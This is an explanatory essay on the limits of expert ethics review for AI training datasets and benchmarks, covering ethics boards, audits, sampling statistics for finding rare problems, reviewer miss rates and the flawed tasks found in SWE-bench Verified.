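# Expert ethics review of AI datasets: why it is a weak safeguard and what an audit of benchmark data requires

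## What does it mean that experts reviewed a dataset for ethical concerns?

In an expert review of a dataset, people with relevant knowledge read its entries, usually before release, and judge whether they are ethically acceptable. Papers that introduce data for artificial intelligence (AI) often report such a review in a sentence or two near the end, under a heading like "Ethics Statement", and conclude that the data raise no ethical concerns. The same brief report can describe weeks of reading or an afternoon spent checking a sample. To judge the review, a reader needs to know how such datasets are assembled and who else might have examined them.

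A training dataset is the data an AI model learns from. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare models. Each entry in a training dataset or benchmark is an item, such as a question with its answer, an image with its label, or a coding task with its tests. A benchmark's reference answers, labels or tests make up its answer key. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) explains that a benchmark ideally stands in for a real task, so that a higher score means progress towards an ability somebody wants.

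Few dataset makers write everything from scratch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) spent three months building *MANBench*, which compares people with models that handle both images and text. They assembled its 1,314 questions and 2,231 images by hand, drawing on social media, Wikipedia, earlier benchmarks and pictures they generated themselves. For *PaperMind*, which tests how well models read scientific papers, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from 3,000 open-access papers and removed those that were too short, too long or badly formatted. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted questions for one of the four tasks, and exchanges between peer reviewers and authors supplied another. MANBench is partly a derived dataset, meaning one made by copying, selecting, extending or relabelling earlier datasets. Its provenance (where the data came from, who made it, and under what consent and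 licence) therefore depends on several other projects.

Someone may check the data at several points along the way, and readers easily confuse four of these checks.

| Check | Who does it | What they look at | What they can stop | What they usually leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Authors, colleagues or hired specialists | The items, all or some | The release of an item | Consent, licences, later uses |
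| Ethics board | A committee, usually at the researchers' institution | The research plan and the treatment of participants | The study, before it starts | The items, data already public, effects on society |
| Conference ethics review | Ethics experts whom the conference calls in | The submitted paper | Publication at that conference | Most items, files already online |
| Independent audit | Outsiders | The dataset and its origins | Nothing directly, though makers may respond | Whatever the audit's criteria omit |

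The website that hosts the finished files may not check them. Longjohn and colleagues note that several popular repositories, including Zenodo and Mendeley, see their role as providing infrastructure and do not review data.

### Reading the items

In the PaperMind ethics statement, Zhao and colleagues write that all pairs of questions and answers "were carefully reviewed and filtered" to remove anything inaccurate, misleading or inappropriate. In the next paragraph, they say that manual checks "were performed only for Task 3", the questions that require evidence from several sources. They did these checks themselves, and looked only at whether the answers were factually consistent and matched the evidence.

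Both passages can be true if software did the rest of the reviewing. Gemini 2.5 Pro cleaned the peer-review exchanges by removing trivial questions and polite acknowledgements. But someone who reads only the first passage will believe that people checked every item for inappropriate content, and the second passage rules that out. The statement establishes that the authors checked the answers in one of the four tasks for accuracy, which is evidence about quality but hardly any about ethics. The manual check did not cover the 294 peer-review exchanges. These are probably the most likely place in the benchmark to find an insult or an indiscretion, because in them real people criticise one another's work.

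Zhou and colleagues went further by having five university students, all native speakers of Chinese, work through MANBench in a pilot study before its release. The students commented on clarity, ambiguity and difficulty, and an appendix also lists "potential offensiveness" among the topics of their feedback. This gave people outside the author team a chance to object. Still, the group was small and similar, and its top scorer answered only 1,021 of the 1,314 questions. The authors say the feedback helped refine the dataset, but they don't report how many items anyone found offensive or how many they removed.

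Experts may disagree about the same dataset. *Data Cards* (2022), which proposes a structured summary to accompany a dataset, describes a set of 30,000 images labeled with people's perceived gender and age range. Internal reviewers checked the set against responsible research practice, and writing the summary "revealed differences in perception across experts". A one-line statement that experts found no concerns leaves out any such differences.

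### Ethics boards and the exemption for public data

An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that approves research on human subjects. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) traces the American system to scandals in biomedical research, and then in social science, that led to regulation; more than 80 countries now have something similar. A board reads a plan that describes who will take part, what the researchers will tell them, and what risks they run. It can stop a study that needs its approval from starting, and it can ask for changes while they are still easy to make.

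Ethics review boards often have no authority over datasets. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*. The rules define human-subjects research narrowly and class existing, publicly available data as minimal risk. A team that collects millions of photographs of strangers from the web without interacting with them may have no human subjects under this definition, and so nothing to submit for review. Even when a board has authority, the rules restrict it from considering consequences for society beyond the study. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, does not solve this problem, because it requires researchers to follow existing protocols only when a study involves "direct" interaction with participants.

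The exemption rests on a flawed premise, that reuse adds little risk. Andrews and colleagues point out that harmless-looking records can reveal private facts once someone combines them, and that researchers have used images of people to predict sexual orientation and criminality. The exemption does have practical benefits. It spares scholars a committee hearing each time they quote a newspaper, and Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, relay a worry from earlier work on internet research that strict rules might push researchers to avoid boards altogether.

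Many people whose data is used also seem to object to its use without permission. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey of Twitter users in which 61.2% did not know that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should not do so without permission. Research with staff at 59 American ethics boards found no consensus on which studies of online social data need review, and the staff reported that they lacked technical expertise. Whether a dataset is exempt from review may therefore depend on the university.

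The ethics statement for MANBench offers less assurance than it first appears to. Zhou and colleagues answer the question about board approval by stating that any data about people came from existing datasets, "which have already been reviewed and approved by the respective institutions". They name those datasets and give their licences, but a licence deals with copyright and does not show that a board reviewed the data. Even a genuine approval would cover only the original study and its purpose. The answer also leaves out the pictures that came from social media, which are used in four of the nine MANBench tasks, including one that asks people and models to infer human emotions. Those pictures may not show any identifiable people, but the statement does not say so.

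Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, were more open about what happened. Their benchmark tests whether a reader can verify the log that an AI agent's software keeps of its own actions, and human annotators read some of the logs. The annotators were acquaintances who volunteered, received a drink as thanks, could stop at any time and consented to the release of their anonymised answers. The researchers "judged the study minimal-risk and did not submit it to a board". Readers can see who made the decision and on what grounds, which is more than most papers offer, but the researchers were judging their own study.

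Their reasoning also centres on the annotators. The authors state that the tasks contain no real person's data, but some of the material comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Pennekamp and colleagues note that project histories on GitHub often include the email addresses of the people who wrote the code. Such data may not have carried over into the benchmark, but the authors don't describe any search for it in their ethics statement.

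*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton, 2021), a study of how the field of computer vision builds its data, found that 5 in 100 papers introducing computer-vision datasets with human subjects mentioned a review board. Other work, including that of Longjohn and colleagues, repeats this figure. It does not describe dataset papers in general, or recent ones, since the sample runs from 1994 to 2020. However, papers introducing datasets with people in them are where one would most expect a board to be mentioned.

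Papers in related fields also rarely mention ethics review. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that only 15 of 143 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that gathered data from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, mentioned a review board. Of 727 studies of the discussion site Reddit that Pennekamp and colleagues cite, 13.9% mentioned any ethics review, mostly to record that the study was exempt. Some of the other studies will not have needed a review, and some may have had one without reporting it, but a reader cannot assume approval, especially from a second-hand account.

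Pennekamp and colleagues describe a 2026 case involving researchers' own data. The preprint server arXiv publishes papers' source files along with the papers, which surprises many authors. These files can contain deleted passages, private comments and even passwords. Most studies that use arXiv as a dataset, including some on plagiarism and scientific misconduct, do not discuss ethics. The team also examined 35 papers that use ogbn-arxiv, a dataset of citations between computer-science papers. Most had no ethics section. Three dismissed the possibility of negative consequences, and another argued that it had collected no new data.

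A citation network is fairly low-risk material, so the omission in those 35 papers matters less than it would for photographs. The three studies that searched the source files for secrets are more informative. All three included ethics statements, of 420 to 1,098 words, but they reached different conclusions about the same public files, for instance on whether to publish the search tools and whether to follow links found in the files.

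Pennekamp and colleagues conclude that public availability should be the starting point for ethical reasoning. In the PaperMind statement, Zhao and colleagues treat it as sufficient, concluding that because the benchmark relies on open-access material, "it does not pose data privacy concerns". They worked from finished PDFs, so leaked passwords are probably not a problem for them, but public availability does not make material harmless.

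### Conference ethics review

Conferences were late to adopt ethics review. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its broader impact on society, good and bad, and added an ethics review in which a team of ethics experts looked at papers flagged by technical reviewers. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the impact statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their mean length was 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", the longest ran to 4,337 words, and about 10% of papers in effect opted out. Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms, though some did think hard about their work. Ashurst and colleagues decline to judge the idea on its first year, because the guidance was light and nobody had examples to follow. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist.

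These statements covered all kinds of machine-learning research, and only 12 of the papers were mainly about data, challenges or software. They are evidence of how researchers write when a venue asks for ethical reflection, but only indirect evidence about datasets.

The 2021 checklist asked authors who used crowdworkers to state the estimated hourly wage, and to describe risks to participants with links to review board approvals "if applicable". According to Hawkins and Mittelstadt, the share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed payment rose from 12% to 54% in a year, while the share that mentioned a review board rose only from 18% to 19%. The samples are small (34 papers and 48), but one plausible reading is that authors are more likely to answer a question when it requires a number than when they can decide whether it applies.

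Ethics reviewers at a conference work mainly from the paper, and they review it only if someone whose job is to judge its technical merit flags it first. A statement that experts found no concerns probably makes a flag less likely, so a weak early check can prevent a later one. Rejecting a paper also does not remove its data from the internet. The documentation for MANBench gives a release date of 10 February 2025 but withholds the maintainer's contact details until the paper is accepted, so the release apparently did not depend on the conference's decision.

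### Independent audits

A dataset audit is a planned examination against stated criteria, with a reported method, measured error and evidence that others can check. Outside auditors have no stake in the dataset's reputation. They can also check more than the items themselves, including where the data came from and whether anybody consented.

An outside investigation that meets only part of the definition can still find problems that earlier checks let through. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined the 2012 version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which much of modern computer vision is built. The dataset had been in use for eight years when they compiled, by hand, a list of images in named categories, including pictures taken up women's skirts, voyeuristic beach photographs and exposed private parts. They released their code and data for others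 to build on.

Their work also covered Tiny Images, a set of 80 million small pictures from the web. Birhane (2022) records in *Automating Ambiguity* that its makers withdrew it after the findings appeared, though the auditors had no authority to make them do so. Prabhu and Birhane did not think outside audits were enough, and called for mandatory ethics boards with real power to check the making of large datasets from the start.

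### The case for expert review

It is still useful to have knowledgeable people read the items. Prabhu and Birhane compiled their list by hand. A person who sees an upskirt photograph knows at once that it should not be in the dataset, and many of the worst items are just as easy to recognize. A dataset is better if its makers have looked at it.

Specialists also notice problems that a general reader would miss. A radiologist, for instance, knows that a scan can carry the patient's name in its margin. Another example concerns data quality rather than ethics. The documentation for a dataset of German bank customers, widely used since 1994, mixed up or misdescribed the values of eight variables. Longjohn and colleagues report that the statistician Ulrike Groemping found the original papers, worked out the correct codes and donated a corrected version in 2019. They argue for this sort of review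 before release, partly because dataset makers have little incentive to look for problems. They also concede that a repository with data from every field will struggle to find a suitable expert for each dataset.

The time needed for a full review depends on the size of the dataset. Zhou and colleagues estimate that answering every question in MANBench takes about ten hours, so one person could read the whole benchmark in a couple of working days. Reviewers have little excuse for checking only part of a set that small and then describing all of it. But viewing all of Tiny Images at one second per picture would take one person more than 22,000 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work.

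### What to ask of an ethics statement

A good statement would let a reader answer five questions. The answers belong in the paper or in the datasheet, a structured document that describes the dataset's purpose, contents and upkeep.

1. Who read the items? Authors, students and hired specialists have different knowledge and different reasons to find nothing. "Expert" also needs an object, since a chemist who can vouch for a chemistry question may know nothing about privacy.
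2. How many items did they read, and how did they choose them? "All items were reviewed" should mean that a person read each one, and if software did part of the work the authors should say which part.
3. What were they looking for? Factual errors, personal data (information that identifies a person or can be linked to one) and demeaning content call for different readings. A reader with instructions to check facts may pass over the other two.
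4. How often did independent readers agree? Researchers call this inter-annotator agreement and often report it as a kappa score, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. None of the three ethics statements above gives one for an ethical judgement.
5. What did they remove, and why? A count with reasons shows that the review had some effect. If the count is zero, the dataset may be clean or the readers may have missed what was there, and a reader cannot tell which without an estimate of recall, the share of the real problems that reviewers find.

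## How likely is a reviewer to find a rare problem?

A reviewer who reads part of a dataset and finds nothing wrong may have missed a problem, either because the sample did not include it or because the reviewer did not notice it. Anyone who knows the sample size can calculate how likely the first is. The likelihood of the second depends on how people search for rare things, which psychologists have studied for two decades with volunteers, radiologists and airport screeners.

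### The chance that a sample contains the problem

Let p be the prevalence of a problem, meaning the share of items that have it. An item drawn at random is free of the problem with probability 1 − p. If the reviewer draws n items, the chance that all of them are free of it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the sample contains at least one problem item is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

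Reviewers also overlook things. If a reviewer recognises only a share s of the problem items they read, each draw leads to a discovery with probability ps instead of p, and the chance of finding at least one becomes:

1 − (1 − ps)^n

The formula can be applied to RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from the files of American tobacco companies, which researchers use to test whether a model can tell a letter from an invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report that human readers found 2,342 US Social Security numbers and 43 statements of somebody's religious affiliation in it. The figures below treat each entry as a separate page to keep the arithmetic simple. Because one page can hold several entries, the true chances of finding one are a little lower.

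For Social Security numbers, p is 2,342 divided by 400,000, or about 0.59%. A random sample of 100 pages has a 44% chance of containing at least one. So a reviewer who read 100 random pages and recognised every number in them would, more often than not, find none, even though the dataset contains more than two thousand. For a 95% chance of finding one, the reviewer would need to read 511 pages. Statements of religious affiliation are about fifty times rarer. A sample of 1,000 pages has a 10% chance of containing one, and a reviewer would need about 28,000 pages for a 95% chance.

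The table extends the calculation to other personal data in RVL-CDIP. Its last column is for a reviewer who recognises 70% of what they see.

| What the reviewer is looking for | Number in the dataset | Chance in 100 pages | Chance in 1,000 pages | Pages for a 95% chance | Pages for 95% if s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data of any kind | 15,956 | 98% | almost 100% | 74 | 106 |
| Social Security number | 2,342 | 44% | 99.7% | 511 | 730 |
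| Age | 219 | 5% | 42% | 5,500 | 7,800 |
| Health status | 60 | 1.5% | 14% | 20,000 | 28,500 |
| Religious affiliation | 43 | 1% | 10% | 28,000 | 40,000 |

The top row shows that anyone who checks just 100 pages of RVL-CDIP for privacy problems will almost certainly find one. But they won't find every kind, and the kinds they miss can be among the most sensitive.

Finding a problem is also much easier than removing it. A reviewer who reads 511 pages has a 95% chance of seeing at least one Social Security number, and will see three on average. Deleting those three would leave more than 2,300.

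All of this assumes a random sample. The first 300 rows of a file are usually not random, because many datasets list their items source by source. A reviewer who reads from the top may see only the cleanest source.

### What a clean sample still allows

Running the same formula in reverse shows how common a problem could still be after a reviewer has read n items without finding it.

If a reviewer finds no problem in n random items, the 95% upper bound on the problem's prevalence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. By convention, this bound is the prevalence p at which n random items would include no problem only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

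A clean sample of 300 pages therefore puts an upper bound of 1% on the share of pages with a problem. In a dataset the size of RVL-CDIP, that is 4,000 pages. The benchmark contains 2,342 Social Security numbers, well below this bound, and about one in six random samples of 300 pages would include none of them.

If reviewers check 300 items and find no concerns, they can claim only that probably fewer than 1% of the items have a problem. That 1% is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. But the check can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which would be terrible for Social Security numbers or images of abuse.

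If a reviewer recognises only a fraction s of the problems they see, the bound rises further, to about 3/(ns). If the reviewer of those 300 pages recognises 70% of the problems, the limit rises from 4,000 pages to about 5,700. Reading the whole dataset removes the sampling uncertainty but does not improve recognition. Someone who read all 400,000 pages and recognised 70% of the problems would miss about 700 Social Security numbers.

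### Why people miss rare things

The value of s may depend on how rare the problems are, as well as on the reviewer. In many search tasks, people miss a larger share of the targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. When they cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which lists later replications with letters, driving hazards, luggage X-rays and skin lesions.

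Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used a working breast-screening service to test whether professionals do better. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience agreed to take part. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 test cases to the radiologists' normal work, 50 with cancer and 50 without, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer. No radiologist reported recognising a test case. Later, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer.

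The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six, so the signs were visible. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

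The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. One would expect this to make them less careful, but they still found more cancers. Evans and colleagues concede that a cleaner experiment is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

The usual explanation distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers wanted considerably more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. According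 to a leading theory, observers also give up on each image sooner. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, so an ethics statement that describes its reviewers as experts gives little assurance that they avoided this error.

Evans and colleagues think the habit is usually sensible. Someone who believes they have seen a flying saucer is probably wrong, and is right to want more evidence. A dataset reviewer who has read 2,000 harmless items has similar reason to assume the next one is harmless.

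People miss very rare targets even more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of rounds of a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage for banned objects. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted 92% of the objects that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This was a game, and some of the rare objects may have been hard to spot for other reasons. Still, 0.15% is a high rate for a dataset problem, and statements of religious affiliation in RVL-CDIP are more than ten times rarer. If a reviewer recognised only 27% of those statements, they would need to read about 103,000 pages, a quarter of the benchmark, to have a 95% chance of finding one.

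Vague instructions also lower s. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, asked people to look simultaneously for three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, and for anything from three categories, such as furniture. Participants missed 9% of the specific objects and 27% of the category members. When category members were the rarer kind, appearing in a tenth of the displays, participants missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category members. The gap disappeared only when category members were four times as common as the specific objects.

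Each experiment had only twelve participants. The authors offer the task as a model of how a radiologist looking for pneumonia overlooks a tumour. It also fairly describes a dataset review in which someone checks whether each answer is correct while keeping an eye out for "anything unethical". The reviewer has a specific target in the answer, but an ethical problem is a rare member of a loose category, and the reviewer may have no example of it in mind.

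### How far this applies to reading a dataset

There are good reasons not to apply these miss rates directly to dataset review. Many of the laboratory studies told participants after every trial whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing learn that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger with this kind of feedback than with none. They warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for settings where feedback is scarce, and a dataset reviewer normally gets none.

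In two of the studies they describe, one on spotting road hazards and one on identifying leukaemia-type blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. The clinic result is better evidence on whether the effect occurs without feedback, since radiologists don't learn whether they were right after each mammogram, but it comes from a single study with 50 cancers.

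Rarity can have the opposite effect when the task is to judge where a category begins. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include milder cases. A reviewer who rates how insulting a sentence is may likewise flag more and more harmless text. A Social Security number leaves little room for this because it is either on the page or it isn't, so the search experiments are the closer comparison.

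These experiments used pictures, whereas a reader of text has to understand each item as well as look at it, and may need background knowledge to see what is wrong with it. That probably makes s lower. But a dataset reviewer can usually go back and change an answer, which would help with the laboratory misses that seem to come from pressing "absent" out of habit.

Reviewers may also miss problems because they are tired or bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses at low prevalence to wandering attention. If they are right, the monotony of finding nothing causes more misses than long hours do. The mammography study is consistent with this, because its radiologists missed fewer cancers in a laboratory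 session of about three hours than in their ordinary work.

Three hours is short for a dataset review, however, since reading MANBench, the image-and-text benchmark discussed above, takes about ten. None of these experiments measured how much the share of problems a person finds drops between the first hour of reading and the tenth, so a careful review would spread the work over several days and give each person the items in a different order.

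The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It gave them short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they got feedback. A similar method worked with airport security staff. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test with five sets of images, only the fourth of which had many banned objects. The screeners were better at finding them in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

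The bursts also produced more false alarms, which are a serious problem in a hospital or an airport. In a dataset review, a false alarm usually means that a reviewer has to check one item again.

Reviewers could use the same method by mixing known problem items into the data they read. This would also give them an estimate of s, which almost no ethics statement includes. The rule of three applies here too, so a reviewer who finds all 20 planted items may still be missing up to about 14% of similar items.

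### Reading where problems are likely to be

Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare problems, so reviewers can use stratified sampling, in which they divide the dataset into groups, or strata, and sample from each one separately. In risk-based sampling, they do most of their reading in the groups where they expect problems.

RVL-CDIP shows how much this can help. Its pages are divided equally among 16 categories, one of which is résumés. Larson and Leach report that, in an earlier sample, 7.7% of the résumés in the test set contained a Social Security number. At that rate, a reviewer would need to check 38 résumés for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 511 pages drawn from the whole benchmark.

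A reviewer who has time for 160 pages and draws them at random from the whole benchmark has a 61% chance of finding a Social Security number. Reading ten pages from each of the 16 categories raises the chance only to 62%. Reading 40 résumés and eight pages from each of the other 15 categories raises it to about 96%. Sampling every category ensures that none goes unread, but almost all of the gain comes from reading more pages from the categories where the risk is higher.

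A reviewer who focuses on résumés learns less about the rest of the dataset. If the 7.7% rate holds for all 25,000 résumés, they contain roughly 1,900 of the 2,342 numbers, and the other 375,000 pages contain about 400. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 400, a reviewer would need to check about 2,700 pages from outside the résumés. A risk-based sample also gives a biased estimate of how common problem pages are in the dataset, unless the reviewer weights each group by its real size.

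Some benchmark makers already use stratified samples, though mostly to check quality. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 66,668 question-and-answer pairs about household hazards in images and videos. Two auditors checked a 10% sample, stratified by source, type of question, and whether the pair belonged to the training or the test set, so that common sources would not crowd out rare ones. They checked whether the visible evidence supported each answer, which is a test of accuracy rather than ethics.

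Their results still provide some information about s. Given the same instructions and material, one auditor marked 1.10% of the answers as inconsistent with the evidence and the other marked 4.26%, almost four times as many. If the stricter auditor was right every time, the other found at most about a quarter of the errors. The stricter auditor may instead have raised false alarms, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

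A flat 10% sample is also too small for the smallest groups. The TSHA test set has 102 pairs based on photographs that volunteers took in homes and workplaces. A 10% sample would contain about ten pairs, and finding no problems in ten is still consistent with a prevalence of up to 26%. Yu and colleagues checked all 400 videos in another small group, made with the video generator Sora, for physical plausibility. Checking every item is better whenever a group is small enough to allow it.

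Reviewers can also choose items by risk after a first reading. In *XDomainBench*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe human quality checks on all 8,598 conversations in their benchmark of scientific reasoning, followed by expert review "for critical cases". This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but they can judge only the cases that the first readers class as critical. If the first readers refer 70% of the real problems to an expert, who recognises 90% of those, the combined s is 63%.

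A more basic limit of risk-based sampling is that it helps only with problems someone thought to look for. A reviewer reads extra résumés because they already suspect that résumés contain identity numbers. The strata in TSHA suit a search for wrong answers. Someone worried about privacy would have drawn them differently, perhaps putting the volunteers' photographs of bedrooms and bathrooms in their own group. Yu and colleagues do run a separate privacy filter on the images taken from internet videos, covering faces, addresses, licence plates and similar details, but this list is also limited to what they thought of.

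The partial remedy is to select some of the items for review purely at random, so that reviewers have a chance of encountering a problem nobody predicted. They may still not notice it. Wolfe and colleagues recall an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and gave it to 24 radiologists who were not expecting one. Twenty of them did not report it.

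## Does it help if several experts read every item?

Having several experts read each item can catch problems that a single reader would miss, but all of them may still miss the same problem. Four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla in the lung scan, so three radiologists picked at random from the 24 would have had a 56% chance of including none of those four. How much extra readers help depends on how often each one misses a problem and on whether they all miss the same ones.

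### The arithmetic of a panel

Suppose k reviewers read every item and each misses a given problem with probability m. If their errors are independent, meaning one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that another will miss the same problem, the chance that all of them miss it is m^k. Three such reviewers who each miss 30% of the problems would together miss only 2.7%.

Reviewers usually have similar training, the same instructions and the same material in front of them. Some problems may therefore be invisible to all of them. Let b be the share of such problems. The reviewers can catch only the remaining 1 − b, so the share that gets past everyone is:

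b + (1 − b)m^k

If b is 10%, three reviewers miss 12.4% of the problems, more than four times as many as before.

| Reviewers | All miss it, if errors are independent | All miss it, if 10% of problems are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 10.0% |

Adding more reviewers like the first three never brings the share of missed problems (last column) below 10%. A fourth such reviewer lowers it from 12.4% to 10.7%. A fourth reviewer who was equally good at finding ordinary problems, and could also find half of the problems that the first three cannot see, would lower it to 5.7%.

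The table assumes that one reviewer's objection is enough to remove an item. If two of the three must object, they miss 21.6% of the problems even when they err independently, which isn't much better than one person reading alone. But removing items on a single objection also discards more harmless ones. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of the harmless items, three reviewers will discard 14% of them under this rule, compared with less than 1% under majority voting.

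### How much extra readers help in practice

One of the few direct measurements concerns personal data, so it bears on ethics as well as quality. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008), three clinicians independently marked names, dates, places and other identifying details in 2,434 nursing notes from intensive care. A single clinician found 81% of the details on average, with a range of 63% to 94%. Two clinicians together found 94%, and three found 98%. Combining their marks produced few false alarms, since 97% of what the three marked was identifying information.

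That is a large improvement, but it would be larger if the clinicians' errors were independent. With each clinician missing 19%, pairs would then miss about 4% and groups of three about 0.7%. They actually missed about 6% and 2%.

The clinicians' true recall may also have been lower than measured, because they helped to write the list they were scored against. Neamatullah and colleagues built this reference list by combining the three clinicians' marks with the output of a prototype search program, and a fourth clinician settled disagreements. Any detail that the clinicians and the program all missed is not on the list, so it doesn't count as a miss, and b appears smaller than it is.

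The task also suited human readers. The clinicians knew which kinds of information to look for, and such details were not rare, appearing about twice in every three original notes.

Reviewers given looser instructions do much worse. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal added nine major errors to reports of medical trials and sent them to 607 peer reviewers, who found 2.6 of the errors on average. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of the reviewers in such an experiment found at most one error. At the average rate, a reviewer misses 71% of the errors, and three reviewers would all miss 36% even if they erred independently. The experiment tested for errors of method rather than ethics, but many ethics reviews give equally loose instructions.

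### Three engineers for every task

The best-documented case of experts reading every item comes from software and concerns only quality. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a reported fault in a real Python project. The model sees the report and the project's code, but not the tests that will judge its fix. The project's developers wrote those tests for their own solution, so a correct fix can fail if a test checks a detail of that solution that isn't in the report.

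OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with the benchmark's makers to remove such tasks. OpenAI recruited 93 experienced Python developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately rated each of 1,699 tasks on whether the report was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Ratings ran from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3.

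This strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI accepted that it was probably discarding good tasks in return for more confidence in the rest. It kept 500, including as many of the hardest surviving tasks as possible, and published the ratings. Few ethics reviews come close to this process, in which the developers had training, a written scale and an entry test, and anyone can check their work.

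*SWE-bench Verified* still contained many faulty tasks, partly because the three developers who rated each task often disagreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuses their ratings to build a dataset for testing automated reviewers. At least one developer objected to the tests in about 1,040 of the 1,699 tasks, but all three objected in only 321. They agreed even less on which reports were unclear, with at least one objecting in about 650 tasks and all three in 61.

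That left about 660 tasks whose tests all three developers had approved. Two of the paper's authors checked these against OpenAI's criteria and dropped 148, mainly because the tests required an error message whose exact wording was not in the report. They also dropped tasks they could not agree on. The first example of a bad task in OpenAI's announcement had the same flaw, a test that demanded the exact wording of a warning.

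Independent errors would not leave so many faulty tasks undetected. If every objection was justified, and the three developers were equally skilled and erred independently, the pattern of agreement implies that each spotted about two-thirds of the faulty tests and that all three missed about 40 tasks. If some objections were false alarms, the expected number is lower still. The actual number, 148, is nearly four times that, and most of these tasks have the same kind of flaw. Some developers may have noticed the exact wording and thought it minor, but a shared habit of excusing a flaw has the same result as a shared failure to see it.

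### The second look

By February 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of the 500 tasks, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Three developers had approved each of those 82 tasks in 2024.

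If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, were broken. The 59% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because a capable model kept failing them, and a faulty test is one of the main reasons a capable model would fail. Nobody re-read the other 362 tasks, so the true share could be higher. Those tasks probably include few tests that reject correct solutions, because o3 kept passing them. They may well include tests so lenient that a wrong solution passes, which a review of the model's failures would not find.

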